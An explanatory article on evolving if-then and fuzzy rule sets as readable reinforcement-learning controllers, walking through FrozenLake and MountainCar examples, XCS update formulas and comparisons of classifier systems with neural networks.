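# Evolved rule-based policies as inspectable alternatives to neural controllers

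## Controllers, rules and what it means to inspect them

A controller is the part of a machine or program that chooses the system's next action based on what it observes. Engineers write some controllers by hand, but many newer ones are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The result is usually a neural network, a long list of numbers called weights that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an observation into an action. Such a network can play a game or balance a robot very well, but its weights mean almost nothing to a person who reads them.

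An older line of work uses an evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection, to find controllers made of if-then rules. Such rules look like something a person could check. Whether they are a real alternative to neural controllers for someone who has to inspect an agent depends on what checking involves and how much performance using rules sacrifices.

### A task on sixteen tiles

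FrozenLake is a standard test task in which a player crosses a frozen lake without falling through a hole. The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* page, part of the documentation for a widely used library of such tasks, gives this as the smaller of its two ready-made maps:

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

S is the start, F is frozen ice, H is a hole and G is the goal. Rows and columns count from 0, so the goal is at row 3, column 3.

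The *state* is the agent's situation at a given step, which here is just the player's position. An *action* is a move left, down, right or up. After each action, the environment returns a *reward* of 1 for reaching the goal or 0 for anything else, including falling into a hole. An *episode* is one walk, which ends at the goal, in a hole or after 100 steps. In the default version, the ice is slippery, so the player moves in the intended direction only one time in three and otherwise slides at a right angle to it, to either side with equal probability.

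The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Bishop, Gallagher and Browne, 2022) uses a γ of 0.95 in its FrozenLake experiments. A player who reaches the goal in six moves, the fewest possible from the start, earns 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Arriving on the twentieth move earns about 0.38, and never arriving earns 0.

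A *policy* maps what an agent observes to what it does, and a controller is a policy used to run a system. On this map, the player can stand on eleven tiles without ending the game, and a policy assigns one of four moves to each, so there are about four million possible policies. Slips make the outcome random, so it makes sense to measure a policy by its average return over many episodes.

### One policy as a network and as rules

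A policy for FrozenLake could be a table with eleven lines. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem with 1.5 million states. Nobody would read a table that long, so policies for larger tasks need a more compact form.

A small network for FrozenLake could take in two numbers, the row and the column, and pass them to eight hidden units. Unit j computes

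hⱼ = max(0, aⱼ · row + bⱼ · column + cⱼ)

and each of the four moves then gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the eight h values plus a constant. The player makes the move with the highest score. The whole network has 60 weights, and training adjusts them until the player tends to reach the goal.

As if-then rules, a policy for the same map can look like this, where the first rule whose condition holds supplies the move:

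1. IF row = 3 THEN right
2. IF column = 2 THEN down
3. IF row = 2 THEN right
4. IF column = 0 THEN down
5. OTHERWISE left

With slipping turned off, these five rules take the player to the goal from any of the eleven tiles, and a reader can confirm this by tracing the paths on the map.

The two forms differ mainly in how far the effect of each number reaches. Their lengths are similar, since the rule sets that Bishop and colleagues evolved for 4×4 maps have seven rules with five numbers in each, or 35 in all, which is not far from the network's 60. Changing the 2 in rule 3 to a 1 can alter the move only for tiles in those two rows. In the network, nearly every weight can affect the choice at nearly every tile, and its effect depends on the values of the others, so nobody can say what a single weight is for. For example, a weight of 0.7 might favour "down" in one corner of the map and do nothing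 in another, because the unit it belongs to outputs zero there.

Printing a policy's arithmetic in full doesn't make its strategy obvious. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives a plain Python policy for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The policy has no hidden units. It computes one score for each of three actions, the first being 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and takes the action with the highest score. It uses only nine numbers, so anyone with a calculator can work out the action for any state. Someone who tries a dozen states will notice that the policy roughly amounts to pushing whichever way the car is already rolling, but the code contains no description of this strategy.

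A reader can find some faults in the FrozenLake rules from the rules and the map alone, without running an episode. For example, row 1, column 2 has a hole on either side. If the ice is slippery, a player who follows rule 2 and tries to go down from there falls into a hole two times out of three.

Slippery ice also increases the return lost by keeping a policy short. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) computed the best possible decision trees for the slippery 4×4 map. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which each end point, or leaf, corresponds to one if-then rule. They proved that no tree two questions deep, with at most four leaves, can earn an average return above 0.37 (with γ = 0.99). The best trees three questions deep, with at most eight leaves, score 0.96 on a scale where random moves score 0 and the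 unrestricted optimum scores 1. In a slippery maze of their own, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while a policy that takes 13.3 steps, only half a step more, fits in a tree of depth 2.

### How evolution finds rules

The usual way of training a network does not suit rules with sharp conditions. It nudges each weight in whichever direction raises the return. A small nudge to "row = 2" either changes nothing or changes the move outright, so there is no slope to follow, a difficulty that Vos and Verwer describe for decision trees. An evolutionary algorithm needs no slope, only a way to score a candidate. The simpler of the two systems that Bishop and colleagues built shows the loop on a 4×4 map:

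1. *Population.* The algorithm starts with 112 random rule sets of seven rules each. A rule consists of a rectangle of tiles and a move.
2. *Fitness.* Each rule set plays the game, and its average return is its fitness. On slippery ice the average covers 30 walks from each of the eleven tiles.
3. *Selection.* The algorithm draws three rule sets at random and makes the fittest of them a parent, then draws again for the next parent.
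4. *Crossover.* With probability 0.7, two parents exchange some of their numbers, which gives two mixed children.
5. *Mutation.* Every number in every child has a 1 per cent chance of changing at random. The edge of a rectangle shifts, or a different move replaces the old one.

The children become the new population, and the loop repeats for 250 generations. On slippery ice, each rule set takes 330 walks, so a full run takes more than nine million, even though the map is simple enough to solve by eye.

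Only the fitness score guides this search. A rule that never fires does not lower the score, so it can remain in the final set, and readers have to work out that it has no effect. The search also cannot guarantee that it has found the best rule set. Vos and Verwer's method can prove that a small tree is optimal, but it requires the exact probability of every outcome of every action. Evolution only requires running the task, or a simulation of it, many times.

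### Following one decision and grasping the whole policy

The most common test of whether a person can read a model is simulatability, which comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton had classifiers in mind and set reinforcement learning aside, but the definition applies fairly easily to policies. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses it and caps the depth of its standard decision trees to meet it.

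Lipton also noted that the test can mean either the work it takes to follow a single decision or the size of the whole model. In a decision tree, the size can grow much faster with depth than the work does. A tree of depth 10 takes ten comparisons to reach a move, which is easy to follow, but it can have 1,024 leaves, which hardly anyone can hold in mind at once. For this reason Lipton denied that rules or trees are inherently readable, and argued that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

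Kohler and colleagues measured the two senses of interpretability by rewriting several kinds of policy as plain step-by-step Python, then recording how long each took to produce an action and how many bytes it filled. Trees scored as easier to simulate than networks on time, but networks could score better on size than trees with a similar number of parameters. Processor time is a crude proxy for the effort a person needs to follow a policy, but the reversal suggests that calling one policy "more interpretable" is incomplete without specifying the sense.

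To understand a whole policy, a reader also has to trace the sequence of moves its rules produce. In the five FrozenLake rules, rule 5 sends the player left from row 0, column 1, back to the start, and reaching the goal then takes seven moves instead of five. Rule 5 looks fine by itself, and a reader notices the detour only by following the moves in order. Kohler and colleagues suggest that this may distinguish policies from classifiers, since an operator might have to read a policy repeatedly until the episode ends.

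How easy a rule is to understand also depends on its inputs. FrozenLake gives the player's position as a single number from 0 to 15. "IF state = 6 THEN down" is the same instruction as "at row 1, column 2, go down", but it is harder to picture. A rule about the brightness of one pixel in a camera image would be even harder to understand.

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software, that a controller has a stated property in every state covered, for instance that a landing craft close to the ground never fires its engine downwards. It is separate from both senses of simulatability, because a proof can succeed for a network that no one understands, and a person can understand a rule set without having proved anything about it.

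### Rules that run the system and rules that describe it

A rule set can be the controller itself, or it can describe another controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts 88 works on readable policies by this distinction. Of these, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 fit a readable stand-in to an opaque one. Direct learning is more common for if-then rules (12 works to 2), while fitting a stand-in is more common for decision trees (17 to 10).

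A stand-in can be wrong about the model it describes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that it must be wrong somewhere, since a description that matched the original everywhere could replace it. A description that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time misleads its reader the other 10 per cent, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Suppose a rule set for FrozenLake matches a network's move on ten of the eleven tiles, a fidelity of 91 per cent, but gives "left" at row 3, column 2, where the network moves right. Every successful walk passes through that tile, so a reader of the rules will conclude that a working controller never reaches the goal on firm ice.

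Two models can produce matching outputs for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the original model never uses race.

How someone obtained the rules matters less here than which policy is running. Suppose an engineer trains a network and then fits rules that copy its actions. If the network still controls the system, the rules only describe it, and Rudin's objection applies in full. If the engineer runs the rules instead, they are the controller, so reading them shows what the system will do. Any copying errors may then reduce the return, but anyone can measure that loss.

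### Five views and four questions

Researchers disagree about how to build an agent that people can inspect. Some evolve the rules of a learning classifier system, a method that breeds if-then rules and learns from reward how good each one is. Others evolve fuzzy rules, whose conditions, such as "speed is high", hold to a degree between 0 and 1. A newer approach uses a language model inside the evolutionary loop to write and revise program code. Others use distillation, in which they train a network first and then train a simpler model to copy its actions. Some would keep the network and study its insides directly. They also disagree about how large rule sets become as tasks grow, how much lower their return is than a network's, whether people can follow the rules, and whether a readable policy helps those responsible for an agent to predict, correct and stop it.

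## The case for evolving classifier rules

Researchers who build learning classifier systems argue that the safest way to get a readable controller is to train one that is readable from the start. The evolved rules choose every action, both during and after training, so no information is lost in converting one model into another, and Rudin's objection to stand-ins does not apply. If the agent does something strange, an inspector can look up which rules matched the state at the time. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) calls such systems highly interpretable because of this traceability.

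The other part of the case is that each rule carries its own record. The most studied system of this kind is XCS. Stein, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay*, list what each of its rules stores besides a condition and an action:

- a prediction p of the return that follows when the agent takes the rule's action in a matching state
- an error ε, which is a running average of the gap between p and what actually followed
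- a fitness F, which reflects how accurate the rule is compared with other rules for the same situation and action
- an experience count, which is the number of updates behind these figures
- a time stamp, a typical group size and a copy count, which the evolutionary search uses

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) gives a nearly identical list for XCSF, a later version of the system.

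Suppose two rules for FrozenLake both recommend "down". One has an experience of 4,000 and an error of 0.002, while the other has an experience of 6 and an error of 0.2. A reader can see from these values that the second rule is little more than a guess, whereas a network's weights come with no record of experience or error.

### From Holland's first system to SAMUEL

John Holland, who also invented the genetic algorithm, proposed learning classifier systems in 1976. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes the first working version, CS-1, which Holland and Judith Reitman published in 1978. Its conditions were strings of 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so 1#1 covers both 101 and 111. Each rule already had a record of its age, how often the system had used it and the reward it predicted. When a rule predicted too much reward, the system cut its prediction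 sharply. The prediction was also the rule's fitness, so rules with erratic results rarely became parents. CS-1 learned a maze with seven locations.

In 1980 Holland replaced this record with a single number, strength. Under the bucket brigade scheme, each rule that acted passed part of its strength to the rules that had acted just before it, so credit flowed back from the reward to the early moves. Strength measured how much reward a rule brought in on average, whether or not the reward was predictable. A rule that receives 1,000 in half of its states and nothing in the rest averages 500, so it ranks above a rule that reliably receives 400, even in the states where the first rule receives nothing. Bull considers this probably the most significant difference between the two designs. Researchers struggled to make the full system work as Holland had envisaged, and interest waned.

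SAMUEL, a system from the US Naval Research Laboratory, dealt with unreliable rules differently. Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990), in *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, used it to evolve tactics for a simulated plane evading a missile. The plane had six sensors, with more than 25 million possible combinations of readings, and nine possible turning rates. SAMUEL evolved a population of 100 complete plans, each with at most 32 rules. Under one sample rule, the plane turns 90 degrees if its last turn was between 0 and 45 degrees, the missile appeared 4 to 14 seconds ago, and the missile's range, heading and speed are within certain bounds.

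An episode returned 1,000 if the plane escaped and 10t if the missile hit it after t seconds. Every rule that had supported an action during the episode then updated its estimates of the mean μ and variance v of the return r:

μ ← (1 − c)μ + cr

v ← (1 − c)v + c(μ − r)²

strength = μ − √v

Here c is a small learning rate. If half of a rule's episodes end in escape and half in a hit at 20 seconds, its mean return is 600 and its standard deviation is 400, so its strength is only 200. Subtracting the standard deviation favours rules that do well consistently.

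When several rules matched, only the strongest rule for each action made a bid, and SAMUEL chose among the actions at random, with odds set by the bids. Grefenstette and colleagues did this so that many weak rules could not combine to make a poor action likely. A reader therefore has to consider at most nine rules at any step, one for each turning rate. The researchers also gave readability as a reason for writing rules about range and speed instead of bit strings, since such rules are easier to explain to human operators and to supplement with expert knowledge.

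SAMUEL gives every rule that was active in an episode the same return, without discounting, whether the rule fired at the start or just before the end. Bishop and colleagues point this out as a weakness, but they report that SAMUEL's plans still evaded the missile at least 80 per cent of the time when the training and test conditions were the same.

### One cycle of XCS

In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, in which a rule's fitness depends only on how accurately it predicts the return and not on how large that return is. This partly revived CS-1's original approach. XCS is a Michigan system, which means that each evolving individual is one rule and the whole population forms the policy. Butz and Wilson (2002), in *An algorithmic description of XCS*, set out the algorithm in pseudo-code, and Stein and colleagues condense it into a loop:

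1. *Match set.* XCS collects every rule whose condition covers the current state. If there are none, it creates one that does, with a random action. This is called covering.
2. *Action choice.* For each action in the match set, XCS combines the rules' predictions into a single estimate of the return. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes picks one at random in order to explore.
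3. *Action set.* The matching rules that recommended the chosen action form the action set. Only these rules learn from what happens next.
4. *Reward update.* The environment returns a reward, and XCS adjusts the predictions and errors in the action set.
5. *Fitness update.* XCS turns each rule's error into an accuracy and compares it with the accuracies of the other rules in the action set.
6. *Genetic search.* If enough time has passed since these rules last took part in breeding, XCS picks two parents from the action set, favouring fitter ones, and creates two children by crossover and mutation.
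7. *Subsumption.* If a child's condition lies entirely inside that of an accurate, well-tested parent, XCS discards the child and adds one to the parent's copy count.
8. *Deletion.* If the population exceeds its limit, XCS deletes rules from anywhere in it. Rules from crowded action sets are more likely to go, which leaves room for rules that cover rarer situations.

The reward update needs a target. If a move ends the episode, the target P is just the reward r. Otherwise XCS waits one step and uses

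P = r + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state)

This is how credit passes back from the goal. In FrozenLake without slipping, moving right from row 3, column 2 reaches the goal, so its target is 1. With γ at 0.95, moving down to row 3, column 2 from the tile above has a target of 0.95 once the estimate for moving right is correct.

Each rule in the action set then moves part of the way towards the target:

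ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(P − p)

With a learning rate β of 0.2, updating a rule towards a target of 0.95 raises its prediction from 0.50 to 0.59 and its error from 0.10 to 0.17. The error rises because the prediction was 0.45 below the target, and it will eventually fall if later targets stay near 0.95.

The accuracy κ of a rule is 1 if its error is below a tolerance ε₀. Above the tolerance it drops steeply:

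κ = α(ε/ε₀)^−ν

With ε₀ = 0.01, α = 0.1 and ν = 5, a rule with an error of 0.005 has an accuracy of 1, while a rule with an error of 0.02 has an accuracy of about 0.003. XCS divides each accuracy by the total for the action set and moves the rule's fitness towards the result. If these two rules share an action set, nearly all the fitness goes to the first, although the second is off by only 0.02 on average.

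### Why accuracy favours general rules

A rule that covers a single tile can be perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone would not produce a short rule set. General rules have an advantage because rules reproduce within action sets. Bull quotes Wilson's argument, which compares two equally accurate rules with the same action, one of which covers everything the other does and more. Their fitness changes by the same amount whenever they are in the same action set, but the general rule also appears in action sets that the narrow one misses, so it has more chances to reproduce. Deletion applies to the whole population, and over time the general rule displaces the narrow one.

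Butz and colleagues worked out the size of this effect in 2004. Let s be the specificity of the population, meaning the share of positions in its conditions that contain a 0 or 1 instead of #. A # always matches, but a 0 or 1 matches a random input only half the time. Among the rules that match, the specificity is therefore

(s/2) / (s/2 + 1 − s) = s / (2 − s)

If half of the positions in the population's rules are specific, only a third are specific in a typical action set. XCS selects parents from the action set, so they tend to be more general than the population. Mutation usually makes rules more specific, and the accuracy requirement stops them from becoming too broad. Butz later proved that XCS can learn a certain class of logical formulas with high probability in polynomial time, so some theory supports the case for XCS, as well as experiments.

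FrozenLake without slipping shows what happens to a rule that is too broad. Going down from row 0, column 1 leads into a hole and returns 0. Going down from row 0, column 2 starts a four-move path to the goal and returns about 0.86. If a rule recommends "down" for both tiles, its prediction settles near 0.43 and is wrong by about that much every time. Its accuracy is almost zero, so narrower rules will soon replace it.

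However, an accurate rule can recommend a bad action. A rule for going left at row 1, column 2 sends the player into a hole, but if it predicts a return of 0, it is perfectly accurate and XCS keeps it. XCS is designed to learn the return of every action in every state, including actions it would never choose. An inspector who wants to know why the controller avoids a move can therefore find a rule that shows the move's low predicted return. The population also contains many rules that a plain list of instructions would leave out.

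Conversely, a rule can give good advice and still count as inaccurate. The rule "In column 2, go down" gives the right move from rows 0, 1 and 2, but the returns are 0.857, 0.903 and 0.950. A single prediction of 0.903 is off by about 0.03 on average, three times the tolerance in the earlier example, so XCS would tend to split the rule into three.

XCSF, which Wilson published in 2002, largely solves this problem by replacing the single prediction with a linear formula:

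p(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the inputs, such as the row and column. Evolution still searches for the conditions, but XCSF adjusts the weights w after each error, much like training a very small network. For column 2, the formula 0.857 + 0.046 × row is within 0.002 of all three returns, so one rule is enough. The reader has fewer rules to read, but each now contains some arithmetic.

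A rule's fitness is relative to that of other rules. Lanzi, a computer scientist at the Politecnico di Milano, notes that a rule that predicts poorly can still have high fitness because no other rule applies in the same situation. An inspector should therefore check the error and experience count recorded with a rule before trusting it.

### A decision by weighted vote

Several rules usually match at once in XCS, and they often disagree about the return. XCS combines the predictions of the matching rules for each action a, weighting each by its fitness:

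estimate(a) = Σ(p × F) / ΣF

Suppose two matching rules recommend "down". The first predicts 0.80 and has a fitness of 0.9, and the second predicts 0.60 and has a fitness of 0.1. The estimate for "down" is

(0.80 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.78

If the only rule for "right" predicts 0.70, the agent goes down.

An inspector who found only the second rule would expect the agent to go right, since 0.60 is less than 0.70. To predict the agent's choice, the inspector needs both rules for "down" and their fitness values. Swapping the two fitness values would lower the estimate to 0.62 and make the agent go right, even though every condition, action and prediction stayed the same. The agent goes down only if the first rule has more than half of the combined fitness.

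The matching rules vote on each action, so reading one rule is not enough to predict the decision. This weakens the claim that a set of if-then rules is readable because each rule is. The claim still holds for single decisions, since a program can print the matching rules and their weights and anyone can check the sum. To understand the whole policy, though, the reader has to know which rules overlap in each part of the state space and how their fitness values compare there.

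The weights also depend on settings that have little to do with the task. *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, by Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, examines UCS, a relative of XCS for data with known correct answers. UCS computes fitness by raising a rule's accuracy to a power ν. The evolutionary search then favours rules with high fitness as parents, and the same number sets how much each rule's vote counts. Suppose one rule with an accuracy of 0.9 votes for one class and two rules, each with an accuracy of 0.6, vote for another. The pair wins by 1.2 to 0.9 when ν is 1, but the single rule wins by about 0.35 to 0.01 when ν is 10. Raising ν to make the search more selective may therefore also change the class that the finished rules predict.

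### Evolving whole rule sets

In a Pittsburgh system, each evolving individual is a complete rule set. Examples include SAMUEL and PPL-DL, the simpler of the two systems that Bishop and colleagues built. PPL-DL needs no vote because its rules are in order and the first match decides the move. A reader can therefore explain a move by finding the first rule that matches, without reading the later ones.

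Their other system, PPL-ST, reuses SAMUEL's idea of strength without most of the supporting mechanisms. Its rules overlap and have no order, and it uses strength to resolve conflicts between them. Each rule computes its predicted return with a weighted formula, as in XCSF, and also keeps an estimate of the variance. Bishop and colleagues report that PPL-ST outperformed XCS on very slippery ice with more compact rule sets, but required more computation.

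Michigan and Pittsburgh systems have different problems assigning credit to rules. A Michigan system scores every rule separately and can learn while it runs, but its fitness measure does not reward a small population. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System*, write that such systems often keep far more rules than the task needs, both good and bad, and have to remove the surplus after training. A Pittsburgh system can set the size of the rule set directly or include it in the fitness score. But it usually changes several rules at once and scores the whole set, so it can discard an improvement to one rule because another rule got worse.

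Each candidate needs many runs, which may be why researchers have mostly used Michigan systems for reinforcement learning. Cheaper computing has made this less of an obstacle. *BASIL* (2025) evolves rule-based policies under an exact limit on the number of rules, while keeping a varied collection of good candidates. It reports compact controllers comparable to deep reinforcement learning on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot. These standard tasks are small, with two to six observation variables, so they are a fairly easy test of the approach.

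### Choosing a small rule set in a separate step

SupRB, a system that Heider and colleagues developed at the University of Augsburg, uses one search to find good individual rules and another to choose which of them to keep. They designed it for regression, which means predicting a number from examples with known answers.

SupRB's first search starts a new rule around a training example, preferably one that the current model predicts badly. It makes 20 variants of the rule with wider bounds, keeps the best and repeats until the rule stops improving. A rule's fitness combines its accuracy with the share of the input space it covers, and doesn't depend on any other rule. The finished rule goes into a pool and never changes again. In the second search, a genetic algorithm chooses a subset of the pool, using a score that rewards low error and few rules. The two searches alternate, so new rules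 can fill gaps in the current selection. In the experiments, SupRB added four rules to the pool in each of 32 rounds, for a total of 128.

Heider and colleagues compared SupRB with XCSF on four datasets, running each system 64 times per dataset. The errors below are mean squared errors, scaled so that always guessing the average would score about 1.

| Dataset | SupRB error | XCSF error | SupRB rules | XCSF rules |
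|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.067 | 0.051 | 3 | 2,253 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.190 | 0.115 | 26 | 962 |
| Concrete strength | 0.142 | 0.169 | 22 | 563 |
| Building cooling load | 0.029 | 0.039 | 13 | 1,029 |

XCSF was significantly more accurate on the first two datasets and SupRB on the last, while the difference on the concrete dataset was not significant. Across all four, the estimated probability that SupRB has the higher error was 63 per cent, against 28 per cent that it has the lower. But SupRB's results varied much less from run to run on three of the four datasets.

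The very large difference in the number of rules probably exaggerates SupRB's advantage. XCSF seems to have got stuck in a loop of creating and deleting rules, and the tuning had chosen unusually large populations. Its error stopped improving long before training ended, so many of the final rules may have contributed very little. Heider and colleagues removed only the rules that had never been used, which cut the population by about 10 per cent.

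A rule in SupRB can also be long. One of the rules for concrete contains 25 numbers: a lower and an upper bound for each of eight ingredients or properties, eight weights and a constant. A reader can still learn from it that, within its bounds, more cement and a longer curing time make the concrete stronger, while more water makes it weaker. The full model has 23 rules, and where several match, SupRB averages their predictions with weights based on their error and experience. A small rule set makes this vote easier to read, but the reader still has to work out how the matching rules combine.

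The main limitation of SupRB for controllers is that it learns from correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the agent isn't told the correct action, and a rule's return depends on what the other rules do later in the episode, so it would be much harder to score each rule independently as SupRB does. SupRB's results are evidence that selecting rules in a separate step can produce small models, but not that it can produce small policies.

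### Where the field stands

Research on evolved rules is still active. Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 papers from about two years in *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)*, a survey for the field's long-running annual workshop. Some of the papers describe practical control problems. One group evolved speed rules for aircraft approaching Tokyo's international airport. In simulation, the rules reduced flight time and fuel use and did better than a decision tree. Other groups used evolved rules to divide computing work between small devices and remote servers.

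The survey also identifies weaknesses: large populations remain a problem, and training is slow on large inputs and datasets. Schönberner and colleagues consider two-phase systems promising but not yet fully established. Besides SupRB, they cite HEROS, a 2025 classification system that first evolves individual rules and then evolves rule sets from them. HEROS beat an established classifier system on noisy data, in some cases with a tenth of the population, but the established system did better on three of five logic puzzles.

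The survey's most important result for anyone who wants to replace a neural controller comes from a study by Steinberger and colleagues, which tested XCS on 51 problems from five established benchmarks. XCS researchers have rarely compared their system with other reinforcement learning methods. In this study, XCS was competitive on the simpler problems and coped well with noise, but it failed completely on two of the five benchmarks. The finding about noise seems to conflict with the FrozenLake results, where XCS fell behind PPL-ST as the ice became more slippery. The kind of noise may matter. On slippery ice, the returns for even a single-tile rule vary from one visit to the next, so the rule's error stays high however precise its condition is.

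Tasks that need a long series of correct moves are known to be difficult for XCS, partly because of discounting. With γ at 0.95, the returns from tiles 33 and 34 moves away from the goal differ by less than 0.01. If the error tolerance is 0.01, XCS can treat a rule that groups such tiles together as accurate, even when they need different moves. Stein and colleagues tried to improve XCS with experience replay, a technique from deep reinforcement learning in which the system stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Replay helped a great deal on tasks with a single decision, but they found that it might worsen the problem with long sequences.

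Several groups now put neural networks inside the rules. Schönberner and Tomforde tested XCSF with and without its genetic algorithm on tasks with many steps. With linear predictions, XCSF performed well enough only with the genetic algorithm. With a small network in each rule, it did as well or better using only the random rules that covering creates, fewer than 60 on average. The networks seem to account for most of the performance in that version, and evolved conditions add little. A rule that contains a network is no easier to read than the network itself.

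In 2025, Lanzi and Loiacono proposed a simpler account of XCS that may make the system easier to combine with current reinforcement learning methods. They describe XCS as a program that estimates the value of each action in a state and updates the matching rules after each step. Seen this way, XCS does the same job as a value network in deep reinforcement learning, but stores its estimates in rules that a person can look up one at a time.

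## The case for evolving fuzzy controllers

Most rules in a learning classifier system have sharp boundaries. If a rule covers positions up to −0.50, the controller may reverse its action when the position changes from −0.50 to −0.49, and a reader may wonder why the boundary is there. A condition in a fuzzy rule, such as "the car is far left", instead applies gradually less as the car moves right.

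Supporters of fuzzy controllers make two main arguments. The first is that operators already describe machines in words like "far left" or "pressure is high", so they can compare a fuzzy rule with their own experience. The second is that because neighbouring conditions overlap, a controller can blend a few rules to produce smooth behaviour that would otherwise need many rules with sharp boundaries.

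The first argument was strongest when people wrote the rules themselves. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar describe in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* how this changed. Until about 1990, researchers mostly built fuzzy systems from expert knowledge and a few simple words, and took readability for granted. In the 1990s they turned to algorithms that extract rules from data. The systems became more accurate, but their rules became extremely complicated. Evolution can have the same effect, so the case for evolved fuzzy controllers depends on keeping the rules few and the words meaningful during the search.

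### From words to an action

A *membership function* gives the degree to which a word applies to a number. A simple one is a triangle that starts at a, peaks at b and ends at c:

μ(x) = (x − a) / (b − a) for x between a and b

μ(x) = (c − x) / (c − b) for x between b and c

Outside the triangle, μ is 0. In MountainCar, the car's position runs from −1.2 to 0.5, and the bottom of the valley is near −0.5. Suppose "left" starts at −1.0, peaks at −0.6 and ends at −0.2, while "right" starts at −0.6 and peaks at −0.2. A car at −0.48 is then "left" to degree 0.7 and "right" to degree 0.3.

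A rule's *firing strength* is the degree to which its whole condition holds. One common scheme takes the smallest degree for "and" and the largest for "or". If the position is "left" to degree 0.7 and the velocity is "high" to degree 0.6, the condition "left and high" holds to degree 0.6. Each rule adds its firing strength to its action's total, and the controller takes the action with the largest total. Unlike in XCS, a rule's contribution doesn't depend on a separate fitness value, so a reader who has the rules and the definitions of the words can work out every decision.

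### Evolving the words and the rules together

*A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Bishop, Gallagher and Browne, 2023) describes Fuzzy MoCoCo, a Pittsburgh system that the three first presented in 2021. It evolves two populations together, one of vocabularies, which define where words such as "left" start, peak and end, and one of rule sets. Neither a vocabulary nor a rule set can drive the car alone, so the algorithm pairs each new member with two partners from the other population and gives it the score of the better pairing.

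A vocabulary has two to five words for each input, and it can pair only with rule sets written for the same number of words. With four words for position and four for velocity, there are 16 combinations, or cells, and each further input multiplies that number. A rule set gives each cell one entry, either "left", "right" or blank, so two rules can never contradict each other. The program then merges entries that differ in only one input, so that "far left and high" and "left and high" become a single rule if both push right.

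The search has two goals, a high return and few filled cells, and keeps them separate instead of adding them into one score. It looks for the *Pareto front*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one goal while at least matching them on the other. The user gets a range of policies and can see how much return each extra cell adds.

In the version of MountainCar that Bishop and colleagues used, every step gives a reward of −1 and an episode ends after 200 steps, so a return of −200 means the car never got out of the valley. They ran the system 30 times, and each run evolved 300 vocabularies and 600 rule sets for 50 generations. Each pairing drove the car from 30 start positions near the bottom of the valley, so a run could take up to 2.7 million episodes.

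Filling more cells improved the return up to five cells and made no difference after that. The best policy had five filled cells, which merged into three rules:

1. IF the position is left AND the velocity is low THEN push left
2. IF the position is far left, left or far right AND the velocity is high THEN push right
3. IF the position is right AND the velocity is very high THEN push right

Its average return was −96.17. Bishop and colleagues got about −96 by dividing the task into a million small cells and computing a near-optimal action for each.

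The first rule drives the car up the left slope to gain height. The second pushes it right once it is rolling that way. The third covers the steep lower part of the right-hand slope, where the car needs a lot of speed to reach the top.

Take the car at −0.48 again, and suppose its velocity is "low" to degree 0.4 and "high" to degree 0.6. The firing strengths are:

- rule 1: min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4
- rule 2: min(max(0, 0.7, 0), 0.6) = 0.6
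- rule 3: min(0.3, 0) = 0

"Left" gets 0.4 of the vote and "right" gets 0.6, so the policy pushes right. If the velocity fell enough for "low" and "high" to swap degrees of membership, the policy would push left.

### How far the three-rule result goes

The small gap between −96.17 and −96 means very little, because Bishop and colleagues rounded the second figure up to a whole number. The three rules may have matched the near-optimal policy. A bigger problem is that every evaluation used the same 30 start positions. The search optimised the policy for those positions, and the researchers then picked the best policy from 30 runs. The score is therefore a training score, and the average over new start positions could be lower.

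The rules also cover only 5 of the 16 cells. Overlap between the words fills part of the gap, but in some states no rule fires. None of the three rules matches a car rolling left at top speed, wherever it is, or a car that is clearly "far right" and rolling slowly left. During training, a policy that reached such a state scored −200, so the winning policy can't have reached one from any of the 30 starts. But if someone pushed the car or started it higher up the slope, the controller might not produce an action. A default rule would fix this, but someone would have to choose it and test the policy again.

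A reader who takes "low" and "left" in their everyday sense would also misunderstand rule 1. Velocity runs from −0.07 to 0.07, so "low" means rolling slowly to the left, and a car that is standing still lies between "low" and "high". "Left" includes the bottom of the valley, where the car starts. To understand the policy, the reader needs a plot of the membership functions as well as the three lines of text.

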